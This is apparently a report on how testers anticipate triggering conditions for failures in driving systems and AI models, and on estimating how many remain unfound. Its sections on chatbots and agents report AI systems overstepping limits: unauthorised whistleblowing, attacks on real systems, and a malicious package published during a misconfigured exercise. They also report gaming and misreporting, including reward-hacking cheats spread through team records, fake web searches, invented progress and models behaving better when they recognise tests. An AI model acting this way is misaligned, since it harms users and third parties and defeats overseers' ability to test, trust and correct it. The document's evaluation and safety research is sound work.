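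Hodge and colleagues count a layout as a triggering condition if the robot breaks a safety limit at any point. This is a loose standard, since the robot also failed in about a fifth of the random runs. To show that the cluster caused the failure, a tester would have to test the robot in the same room with the cluster moved.

The automatic verdicts need checking too. In *Bug2Scenario* (2026), six language models wrote 360 variations on 30 known failures of driving software. The failures came from a pool of 169 that an earlier tool had found. People who audited the pool found that 13 cases had a different type of failure from the one on record, and they were uncertain about 19. A language model that learns from such records will sometimes propose tests for a failure that didn't happen as described.

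### Wide reading against shared blind spots

Supporters of machine suggestions argue that a language model has been trained on more accounts of failure than any team could read. Yang and colleagues argue something similar, and their graphs support it, since a few minutes of automated questions recovered nine-tenths of the concepts people had collected. Language models can also bring ideas from one profession to another. Machine learning researchers have written about misleading backgrounds, so a language model could well suggest the cow on asphalt to a team of camera experts.

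Sceptics reply that a graph containing 91 per cent of the known concepts reproduces what people had already thought of, which does not show that the method can find what they missed. Rastogi and colleagues expected AdaTest's suggestions to lack variety because language models under-represent the diversity of the real world. The engineers' details that disappeared in *SAFARI* suggest the same limitation.

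Familiar suggestions are still useful. A small company without a radar expert can get a reasonable first list in an afternoon, and even Microsoft's experienced team learned from a list of ordinary skills. But the sceptics are right about how to measure novelty. A fair test would ask a language model to add to a list that experts had finished, then count how many of the additions a simulator or a track test confirms. Hodge and colleagues come closest to this, but they compared their models with chance, not with engineers.

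Sceptics also worry that a language model will have the same blind spots as the system it is testing, especially when both learned from the same text. One of the two AdaTest++ tasks was a small check on this, because GPT-3 wrote questions for a chatbot that also ran on GPT-3. Testers still found about 20 failures each, including invented restaurants and a claim that there is no scientific proof that the Earth is round. Writing a question doesn't require knowing the answer, so a model can help find its own errors as long as somebody else marks the answers. But the testers wrote 37 per cent of the failing questions themselves, compared with 20 per cent in the other task. Shared blind spots could be one reason, although the tasks differed in other ways and only three people did each.

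A camera's object detector learns from pictures, so it probably shares fewer weaknesses with a language model than a chatbot does. For cars, the bigger limitation may be a lack of published information. Yang and colleagues warn that a language model gives poor guidance on subjects that are very new, highly specialised or confidential. A language model could easily have suggested a stopped school bus as a test for Waymo's taxis, but it would have needed Waymo's own documents to anticipate the conflict between the software's rules.

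## Anticipating how chatbots and AI agents will fail in use, 2022 to 2026

Waymo's engineers knew which cities their taxis would drive in, but general-purpose language models have no fixed operational design domain. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, hundreds of millions of people have used such models for whatever they like, and no developer can predict what the next request will be about. A developer can forbid some uses, and a bank can restrict its own chatbot to questions about accounts, but testers still have nothing like a carmaker's list of roads, weather and speeds.

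The problem grew when companies turned the models into agents, which use tools and act over many steps. An agent that misunderstands a request can delete files as well as give wrong answers about them.

### What triggers a failure in a conversation

A triggering condition for a chatbot or an agent is a feature of the model's input, such as the wording of a request, an earlier message, a document or a tool result. This fits Czarnecki and Kuwajima's rule that a triggering condition must affect the system's input.

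*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for such conditions in real conversations. Language models search for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then assess whether ChatGPT caused this. ChatGPT is about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour in these conversations as in others. Nobody has to specify in advance which failures to look for. The table shows three of the cases the models found and the condition each suggests.

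| Possible triggering condition | What ChatGPT did |
|---|---|
| A request for a spreadsheet macro could mean deleting certain cells or whole rows | It wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking or making a backup |
| A user asks about an earthquake that the available sources don't cover | It described a different earthquake and repeated the answer when the user objected |
| A user wants work done in the background, which ChatGPT couldn't do | It promised delivery times and invented progress |

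To confirm the first condition, a tester could write pairs of requests that differ only in whether they specify cells or rows, then count how often the model deletes rows the user wanted to keep. Each version needs many runs because a model can answer the same request differently each time. A triggering condition here usually makes failure more likely but not certain.

Searching for unhappy users also has an obvious gap. Someone who receives a pleasing but false answer may leave the conversation satisfied.

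### Incident databases, system cards and guides

Testers can also start from failures that other people have recorded. The public AI Incident Database accepts a report if it describes a specific event and a harm or near harm that probably wouldn't have happened in the same way without the AI system. Its founders want developers to look up past failures to avoid similar mistakes.

Many of the entries give little help in guessing how a model will fail in ordinary use. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies 51 per cent of the database's incidents as intentionally caused, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. When someone makes a deepfake to commit fraud, the system may work exactly as that person intended. Only 2 per cent of the incidents happened before a system's release, so the database contains few of the failures that developers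 found in their own tests.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is narrower and leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR grades each incident on two four-tier scales, one for how far the agent overstepped its task and one for how much it deceived people. The tiers are based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. A tester could take an incident from a low tier and vary the task to see whether the same agent reaches a higher one.

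METR warns that companies may have failed to notice worse incidents or chosen not to disclose them. Companies may also choose not to disclose incidents that resemble ones they have already shared. OpenAI gave this reason for not disclosing its agents' takeover of a German wiki, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Similar incidents are useful to testers because they show which details can change without preventing the failure.

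Summaries need checking too. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor with a machine-written summary, mentions breaches at two other companies but also says that no agents left OpenAI's network. Anyone writing a test from this entry would have to check the original reports to understand how these two statements fit together.

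System cards, in which laboratories describe a new model and its test results, often describe the test conditions in more detail. The card for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes a test for self-preference in which the model must pick the best of several items, one of which carries its own name. Other researchers can rebuild such a test for their own models.

Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* bases its tests on a product's policy instead of past events. Testers treat each kind of output that the policy forbids as a way the product could fail. They write a few dozen requests for each, covering common and unusual uses, then use software to produce more. The requests should differ in length, vocabulary, phrasing and subject. Google includes innocent-looking questions on sensitive subjects such as health or finance, where an ordinary user is most likely to meet a failure. People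 then check the labels that automatic classifiers assign with low confidence.

### Stochastic error ascent

If a chatbot gets one football club's history wrong, a tester might guess that it will also be wrong about similar clubs. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of guess. Its method, stochastic error ascent, searches Wikipedia for passages that a model knows little about. The method needs only the model's answers, so it also works on models whose internals are secret.

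1. The computer draws 40 paragraphs from 13 broad categories of Wikipedia. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, turns each paragraph into multiple-choice questions and rephrases them, which gives 25 questions per paragraph.
2. The model under test answers them. A paragraph on which it gets more than half the questions wrong becomes a "source error".
3. The computer converts text into embeddings and looks for passages similar to the source errors. To save time, it first compares them with the summaries of articles, then with the paragraphs inside the closest articles. It takes up to 50 matches for each source error and draws the next 40 paragraphs from these at random.
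4. It records which source errors led to which new ones, and drops those that lead nowhere useful. It also removes each source error from the collection, so the search can't go round in circles.
5. It repeats the process until the budget runs out.

The rule for dropping a source error p uses the average error rate of everything found by following it:

π(p) = (sum of the error rates of p's descendants) / (number of descendants)

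The computer drops a paragraph p if π(p), the model's average error rate on the paragraphs that p led to, is below 0.5. Suppose the model got 60 per cent of the questions wrong on one paragraph, but only 20, 40 and 50 per cent on the three paragraphs it led to. Those three average about 37 per cent, so the computer stops looking for paragraphs like the first one.

Song and colleagues ran 20 rounds on each of eight models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, or 800 paragraphs and 20,000 questions per model. The table gives the cost for four of the models.

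| Model | Writing the questions | Answering them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | $28.16 | $48.36 | $76.52 |
| o1-mini | $31.09 | $39.71 | $70.80 |
| GPT-4o | $32.90 | $7.91 | $40.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | $28.24 | $0.35 | $28.59 |

The collection has 28.8 million paragraphs. Testing all of them at these prices would cost about a million dollars even for GPT-4o mini. The search covers fewer than 3 in every 100,000 paragraphs.

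The models got an average of 38 per cent of the questions wrong, compared with 30 per cent for the same number of questions from AutoBencher, an earlier method that builds hard tests around a given topic. Song and colleagues put the cost per error at a ninth of AutoBencher's. They also report finding 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, in which a language model invents tasks from its own knowledge. That comparison is looser because it counts failed tasks for one method and failed paragraphs for the other.

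When the researchers replaced the search with random paragraphs, the error rate barely rose over the 20 rounds, so the similarity between errors helps find more of them. Five students also checked 1,000 questions and found every answer in its source paragraph. But they were checking answers against the text, and a question can match its paragraph and still be unclear to someone who hasn't read it.

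The output is a list of passages, with no explanation of what makes them hard. Song and colleagues had a language model summarise the errors, and its summary listed possible weaknesses in chronology and in details of location. Both categories are vague, but a tester could make the chronology one more precise by writing questions from the same paragraph, some with dates and some without.

The search also depends on the paragraphs it starts from. If none of the first 40 reveals a weakness in, say, maritime law, later rounds may never reach that subject. And because the search deliberately collects hard passages, the 38 per cent does not measure how often a model is wrong in ordinary use.

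### Auditors that build the scene

To test for behavioural failures, such as flattering a user or hiding a mistake, a tester has to set up a situation and judge what the model does. The tester can't look up the right answer on Wikipedia. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that automates most of this work.

In Petri, the tester writes a "seed", a short description of a situation to try. A language model called the auditor then simulates that situation for the model under test. It writes the instructions and the user's messages, invents tools and their results, and can return to an earlier point to try something else. Another model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for qualities such as deception. AdaTest and Weaver also turned a person's ideas into more tests, but Petri can simulate a whole working day at an invented company.

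People still have to think of the seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) recommends brainstorming widely, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues, then trying rough versions on several models and reading the transcripts. This is error guessing in which a language model sets up the scenarios that people think of. The January 2026 release had 181 seeds, up from 111.

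Anthropic's first trial of Petri, on 14 models, shows how the tool can isolate a triggering condition. In some transcripts, an agent doing routine office work found evidence of wrongdoing in its employer's files and reported it to outsiders without permission. Anthropic changed one feature of the situation at a time, and the behaviour became much rarer when the instructions no longer gave the agent freedom to act on its own. For GPT-5, the score fell from about 0.25 to under 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also fell, though less consistently, when the company's leaders weren't involved or the wrongdoing was less serious.

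Some agents reported companies for putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the sea. A story that merely looked like a scandal could be enough to prompt a report, so a tester who had listed "serious crime in the files" as the condition would have been partly wrong.

Bloom, a companion tool, measures how common a named behaviour is in four stages (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). One model interprets the tester's description of the behaviour, then invents scenarios that might bring it out. It then runs the scenarios on the model under test, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The usual result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Given examples in the style of the Sonnet 4.5 system card, Bloom ranked four Claude models for self-preference in the same order as the card did.

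In 2026, Anthropic joined the two tools and handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people outside the company would see Petri's results as neutral.

### How reliable are the scores?

In these tools a language model serves as the test oracle, so its verdicts need checking against people's. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared the results with scores from 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. Both had an advantage, because the researchers had refined the judges' instructions by studying these two models' mistakes.

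The researchers also tested whether Bloom could find behaviours they had planted. They instructed a model to show one of ten quirks, such as growing steadily more cheerful, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. Bloom told the two apart for nine quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often.

The choice of auditor matters as much as the choice of judge. The cheerful model scored about six points higher than the ordinary one when Opus 4.1 was the auditor, but only about one point higher when GPT-5 was. A low score can therefore mean that the auditor was bad at bringing the behaviour out. Bloom is also unsuited to questions such as whether a program works, because the judge may not be able to tell.

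*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder trial, in which a person and an auditing agent examined five models. Anthropic had trained three of them to sabotage its work without hiding the sabotage. The investigators identified all three and accused neither of the others. They knew what kind of failure to look for, which wasn't the case with the failures Anthropic discovered that summer.

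### The exercise with no solution

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. Each model was looking for a hidden piece of text on a fictional target. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the exercises and the connection was open.

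In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real. The wrong configuration was an ordinary fault, but it was outside the model, as part of the conditions in which the model operated.

| Link in the chain | In the Mythos 5 incident |
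|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | A tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets the task continue, and to accept harm along the way |
| Triggering condition | Mixed signs of simulation and reality, in an exercise that had no solution within its proper limits |
| Wrong output | The conclusion that real systems are simulated |
| Hazardous behaviour | Publishing the package, which 15 outside systems installed |

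Anthropic had already described milder forms of both tendencies in its system cards, but nobody had guessed the condition under which the more serious forms would appear. The company says it had never tested a security exercise that combined mixed signals with an unsolvable task.

Parts of the condition were familiar, but the danger came from their combination, as with snow and darkness in the moose example. Anthropic had built early training exercises in which the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting that. It left them out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it was concerned that they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. In about 0.025 per cent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 had also excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was only simulated.

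The same faulty setup also exposed different weaknesses in different models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise, because the company had the same name as the fictional one. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Testing for Opus 4.7's weakness requires varying the hints about authorisation, because a test that varies only the evidence that the systems are real would miss it.

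Anthropic then turned the incidents into tests. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent, respectively. These rates are hard to interpret because the auditor was trying to provoke the behaviour. The models also took these actions only after concluding, correctly this time, that something about the situation was fake.

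Another set of tests used ordinary programming and data tasks that an agent could finish only by crossing a clear boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. So the guess behind these tests, that an impossible task can make an agent reckless, also applies outside security exercises.

### A teammate's accepted cheat

All four Claude incidents involved a single agent, but companies increasingly run agents in teams that read each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether working in such teams creates its own triggering conditions. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with a faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. Honest agents could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Cheating meant writing code just to satisfy the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

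| What the agent had in front of it | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| The problem and a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A team record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A team record with a teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same kind of record, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A record in which an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat | 34% |

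A developer who tested the programming agent by itself would have found it fairly honest. The comparison also identifies a condition few people would list, a plain sentence in the team instructions about how the system accepts work. When Vaid removed that sentence and left the record empty, the rate fell to 6 per cent.

Rejecting a cheat helped less than one might expect, probably because other agents could still see in the record how to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, where no work was marked as accepted, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. A warning from an honest agent reduced cheating, but most agents still cheated if the record showed that an earlier cheat had been accepted.

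The condition didn't affect every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model more likely to copy cheats than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the task. The experiments used only one type of problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

A real case suggests that agents can come up with the first cheat themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in the spring of 2026, OpenAI's models used a message board they had set up to swap notes on how to cheat in a security test, and that staff didn't notice for weeks. The message board resembles Vaid's shared record, but there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of the agents would have cheated without the notes. Anthropic has since begun adding teams of agents to its tests.

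### When a model recognises the test

A tester can guess the right condition and still miss the failure if the model detects the test and behaves better than it would in use. This problem doesn't arise when a car is tested with a dummy moose, because the car can't detect the dummy and brake more carefully.

Suppose an agent deletes files without asking in 10 per cent of ambiguous requests, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95 per cent of tests. A tester should then expect one failure in 200 tests, compared with 20 in 200 real requests.

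Models often recognise tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts of its own work into tests and real use. It identified at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests, and mistook only 5.4 per cent of real conversations for tests. The clues were often simple, such as exam-style questions. A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one unprompted or act on it, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on how often it does.

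In the Claude incidents, the model made the opposite error and treated a real situation as a test. A laboratory test can therefore hide a failure that would occur in use, or produce one that occurs only because the model correctly concludes that nobody can get hurt.

Developers of testing tools have tried to make their scenarios more convincing. Petri 2.0 added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and Anthropic revised the seeds. Together these changes produced a median drop of 47 per cent in how often Claude models mentioned being tested. But the opportunities for bad behaviour were also harder to spot among the duller material in the revised scenarios, and some models overlooked them.

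Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) went further in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, using an auditor that drafts several versions of each message and a copy of the model under test that criticises them and picks the most realistic. The researchers then showed the model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which looked more real. If the two were indistinguishable, the model would pick the audit half the time. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the audit 26 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent, but GPT-5.5 did so only 6 per cent of the time, up from 1 per cent.

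More realistic tests can also remove the conditions that trigger a failure. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, when it had documents proving wrongdoing, had been bluntly told to drop the matter and couldn't reach a person. The more realistic audits never produced that combination, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels. Its better score therefore doesn't show that the weakness has gone. The same audits made Sonnet 4.6 look worse, because it went along with harmful requests that arrived gradually during routine work.

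*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by artificial surroundings. A test that makes the model suspicious still represents real use if a real user's request would make it equally suspicious. To tell the two kinds of suspicion apart, the researchers collected records of their institute's everyday work with a coding agent.

### Replaying real conversations

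Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, test a new model on real conversations instead of invented scenarios. They take a random sample of conversations with an older model, from users who allow this, and remove the names. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and let the new model write the next reply. Other models search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. People turn each kind that matters into written instructions for a grader, which counts how often it occurs. After release, the same grader counts it in real use, so anyone at the company can check whether the forecast was right.

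GPT-5.2 mentioned a test or showed signs of recognising one about as rarely in these replays as in real conversations. The replays also predicted changes in the frequency of failures better than a collection of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which is close to an error guesser's list. Among failures whose frequency changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the collection, little better than chance. The collection was designed to put models under stress, though, not to forecast.

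Replays can also reveal failures that nobody has listed. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI learned of this only after release, but Williams and colleagues later found that auditing replayed conversations would have revealed it beforehand.

For GPT-5.4, however, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases of this behaviour per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute the error to differences between the replay and the live system. Overall, the replays were about as accurate as assuming that every failure would stay as common as before, and they did better mainly where something had changed. Rare failures may not appear in the sample at all.

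Agent sessions are harder to replay because the result of each step depends on files and services that have since changed. OpenAI has another model imitate the tools, using the original records and a copy of the old code. When a model was asked to tell the real ending of a session from the imitation, it chose the imitation 49.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.6 per cent when the imitation was made without the records and code.

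Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's records. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat estimates were least accurate for technical failures and failures by agents, because people now use models for work that hardly existed when WildChat was collected. Even OpenAI's private records would not include a mislabelled exercise with an open internet connection until an agent had been through one.

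## Estimating how many triggering conditions remain unfound

ISO 21448 requires developers to show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is low enough. A list of guesses can't show this by itself, because testers don't choose guesses to represent ordinary use. Since about 2018, researchers have tried to estimate what these lists leave out, often with methods that ecologists use to count species.

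### Why guessed tests fail too often

Suppose testers run 100 tests on a detector in two conditions they suspect, and it fails 30 of them.

| Condition | Share of encounters on the road | Failures in tests | Failures as a share of all encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large animal at dusk | 0.1% | 20 of 50 | 0.04% |
| Snow at night | 0.5% | 10 of 50 | 0.10% |
| Everything else | 99.4% | Not tested | Unknown |

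The detector failed 30 per cent of the tests, but these two conditions cause failures in only 0.14 per cent of encounters. The testers picked them because they looked likely to cause failures, so the 30 per cent mostly reflects how well they guessed. Weighting each result by how common the condition is corrects for this, but it leaves the last row blank. A failure rate of 0.2 per cent in all other encounters would cause more failures than both conditions together.

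Random samples of ordinary driving would fill in the last row, but slowly. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* points out that almost the whole budget for such tests may go to safe cases.

### Driving without a failure

If a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability of no failures in T hours is e^(−λT). Suppose a company wants to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that its system fails less than once in 100,000 hours. It needs a test so long that a system failing exactly that often would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through without a failure:

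e^(−T/100,000) = 0.05, so T = 100,000 × ln 20 ≈ 300,000 hours

A single failure during the test raises its required length to about 474,000 hours. Bosch's target for its location sensor was one dangerous error in 100,000 hours, so its 1,000 hours of driving could not have confirmed that the sensor met the target.

The hours must also be representative of how customers will use the system, somebody must notice every failure, and the system must not change. A hundred cars driving ten hours a day would need 300 days to accumulate the hours. If the company updates its software every week, each version gets only 7,000 hours. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that any software update or change in the cars' surroundings may invalidate earlier experience (Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion).

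Serious crashes are rarer, so testing for them requires even more driving. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) gives the example of a car that should have one critical mishap in 100 million miles. Koopman recommends testing for three to ten times that distance. The upper end, a billion miles, is about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

### New types among the failures already seen

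A team that has seen failures can learn from how often each type recurs. Suppose it takes a random sample of 200 failures from use and sorts them by type, and 24 of them are the only one of their type. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next failure will be of a new type is

types seen once / failures sampled = 24 / 200 = 12%

We can see why by picking one of the 200 at random and treating it as the latest to happen. It would look new if it was the only one of its type, which is true of 24 of the 200.

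By this estimate, if engineers fixed every type in the sample perfectly and caused no new failures, about 12 per cent of failures would remain. A system that used to fail once in 1,000 hours would then fail about once in 8,300. The estimate doesn't show whether those remaining failures would come from five types or five thousand.

The 200 failures must be independent and come from the same kind of use as future ones, so failures from an error guesser's tests don't qualify. The estimate also depends on how the team sorts the failures. If the team splits "fog" into light fog, heavy fog and fog with a hidden sign, more types will contain only one failure, and the estimate will rise.

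*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies such estimates to fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of test inputs for other software. It treats each input as an animal and each path through the code as a species. In one example, a fuzzer tested an image-processing library for 12 hours. It generated 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths were each followed by only one input. The estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path was therefore 447 in 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. None of the inputs crashed the library, and *STADS* counts a crash as a new species, so the same figure is an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause one. This limit applies only to inputs that this fuzzer could generate.

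Estimating the total number of species is harder. Böhme uses a formula called Chao1, in which S is the number of species found, n the number of inputs, and f₁ and f₂ the numbers of species seen once and twice:

total = S + ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2 f₂)

After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths. It had found 447 of them only once and 70 twice, which gives an estimated total of about 6,370. After a week, it had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total was 5,408. If the later estimate is right, the earlier one was about 18 per cent too high.

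Fuzzers also learn from what they find, which makes a given error more likely to turn up as the search continues. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) develops estimators that account for this. The same problem would affect estimates from any search that learns from earlier failures, including AdaTest's.

Another problem is that one run can produce many discoveries at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth run enters a rarely used part of a program. After that run, 1,021 pieces of code have each been reached by only one run, so Good–Turing estimates a probability of 1,021/100, or 10.21, which is impossible. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that reached at least one such piece of code. There are three, so the estimate is 0.03. On real programs, their method's median error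 was a fifth of Good–Turing's. A carmaker could do something similar by counting a drive through a snowstorm once, even if it produced ten new types of failure.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good–Turing estimation to machine learning. It estimates how often a system will encounter conditions that have too few or no examples in its data.

### Two teams and the conditions they share

Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method is called capture–recapture. A company could apply it to error guessing by asking two teams to look for triggering conditions separately.

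Suppose one team finds 40 conditions, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30 per cent. If it also found 30 per cent of all the conditions that exist, its 30 conditions imply a total of 100:

total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, which leaves 42.

For this to work, the teams must search independently, and each condition must be about as easy to find as any other. The set of conditions must not change between searches, and people must be able to tell when two entries describe the same condition. Even then, with only 12 conditions in common, a standard approximation gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 65 to 130.

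The estimate is very sensitive to the overlap, as the next table shows for teams that still find 40 and 30.

| Conditions in common | Estimated total | Found so far | Apparently unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 | 64 | 136 |
| 12 | 100 | 58 | 42 |
| 20 | 60 | 50 | 10 |

Two teams of camera engineers will both think of glare, and perhaps neither will think of a cow on asphalt. Their similar training increases the overlap between their lists, so the estimate of how many conditions remain is too low and the combined list looks nearly complete. The estimate would be the same if there were 1,000 more conditions that neither team could have thought of. A large overlap between similar teams is therefore poor evidence that they have finished, though a small one is a useful sign that many conditions remain. Teams with very different expertise can make the estimate too high, because a radar team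 and a training-data team may have very little overlap even if few conditions remain.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects capture–recapture for security flaws found by fuzzing because the discoveries are not independent and it isn't always obvious whether two crashes come from the same flaw. Triggering conditions can also be hard to match, since one team's "low sun" and another's "faded lane markings" might describe the same failure.

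### Have the recorded drives included everything?

*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) compares the search for scenarios to collecting football cards. A collector who has bought many packets without finding a new card can work out how common a missing card could still be.

1. The team sorts its recorded drives into types of scenario, such as lane changes and emergency braking, and calculates how common each type is.
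2. It adds an imaginary type that nobody has seen and gives it a probability.
3. A computer draws scenarios at random until it has drawn every type, including the imaginary one. It repeats this many times.
4. The team looks up how many draws were enough in, say, 99 per cent of the repetitions. If it has recorded more scenarios than that without finding a new type, it can stop collecting.

The table gives the results for an invented set of 50,000 highway scenarios of 45 types.

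| Probability of the imaginary type | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,594 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,561 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 512,982 |

The 50,000 scenarios are enough to rule out a missing type that occurs once in 10,000 scenarios, but not one that occurs once in 100,000. A direct calculation for the imaginary type alone gives about 460,000 for the last row, so the simulated figure seems slightly high. The number of types already known made little difference because the rarest type determines how long the search takes.

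Hauer and colleagues warn that the method depends on where the cars drive, since more data from flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. They treat whether a team has tested each type of scenario thoroughly enough as a separate problem. A low sun could hide the car in front during an ordinary lane change, so a team could record every type of scenario and still miss that triggering condition.

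### The heavy tail

Koopman's 2018 slides explain why finding and fixing failures may bring little improvement by comparing two imaginary cars. Each car encounters a dangerous surprise once every million miles, but one can encounter 100 kinds of surprise and the other 100,000.

| After a billion miles of testing | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
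| Kinds seen | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after perfect repairs | No known kinds left | 1.01 million miles |

Both companies would have recorded and fixed about 1,000 surprises, but the second car would hardly be any safer. Its surprises have a heavy tail, with so many rare kinds that together they make up much of the risk. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman's summary of the argument, concludes that fixing the failures found by driving might never make such a car acceptably safe. The car would also need to detect that it is in an unfamiliar situation and respond safely.

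Koopman invented these numbers, and the slide about the real world's heavy tail has a question mark in its title. But a company could use the Good–Turing estimate to find out which of the two cars its own resembles. For the first car, almost no surprise would be the only one of its kind, so the estimate would be close to zero. For the second, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only ones of their kind, so the estimate would be about 99 per cent.

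Some rare triggering conditions are new combinations of familiar things. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any reasonable set of training pictures contains people, poles and stop signs, so a list of objects would look complete even if this case were missing.

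### Forecasting a language model's rare answers

A chatbot may answer billions of requests a day, while a typical safety test has hundreds or thousands. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test whether a known kind of bad answer would appear in a much larger number of requests.

The researchers gave each request an elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A request that looks harmless when tested once may have a probability of 1 in 10,000. In most of the experiments on misuse, the researchers calculated the probability of a specific harmful answer, which takes much less computation than generating thousands of answers and counting the harmful ones.

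The forecast uses only the ten highest probabilities in the test. As the number of requests grows, the highest probability, p, tends to rise, with −ln p shrinking by about the same factor for each tenfold increase.

| Requests | −ln p | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |

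In tests on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances, the method used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities. A tenfold error is large, but a developer can still use such a forecast to anticipate a failure that the test never produced.

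Small probabilities also add up. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent.

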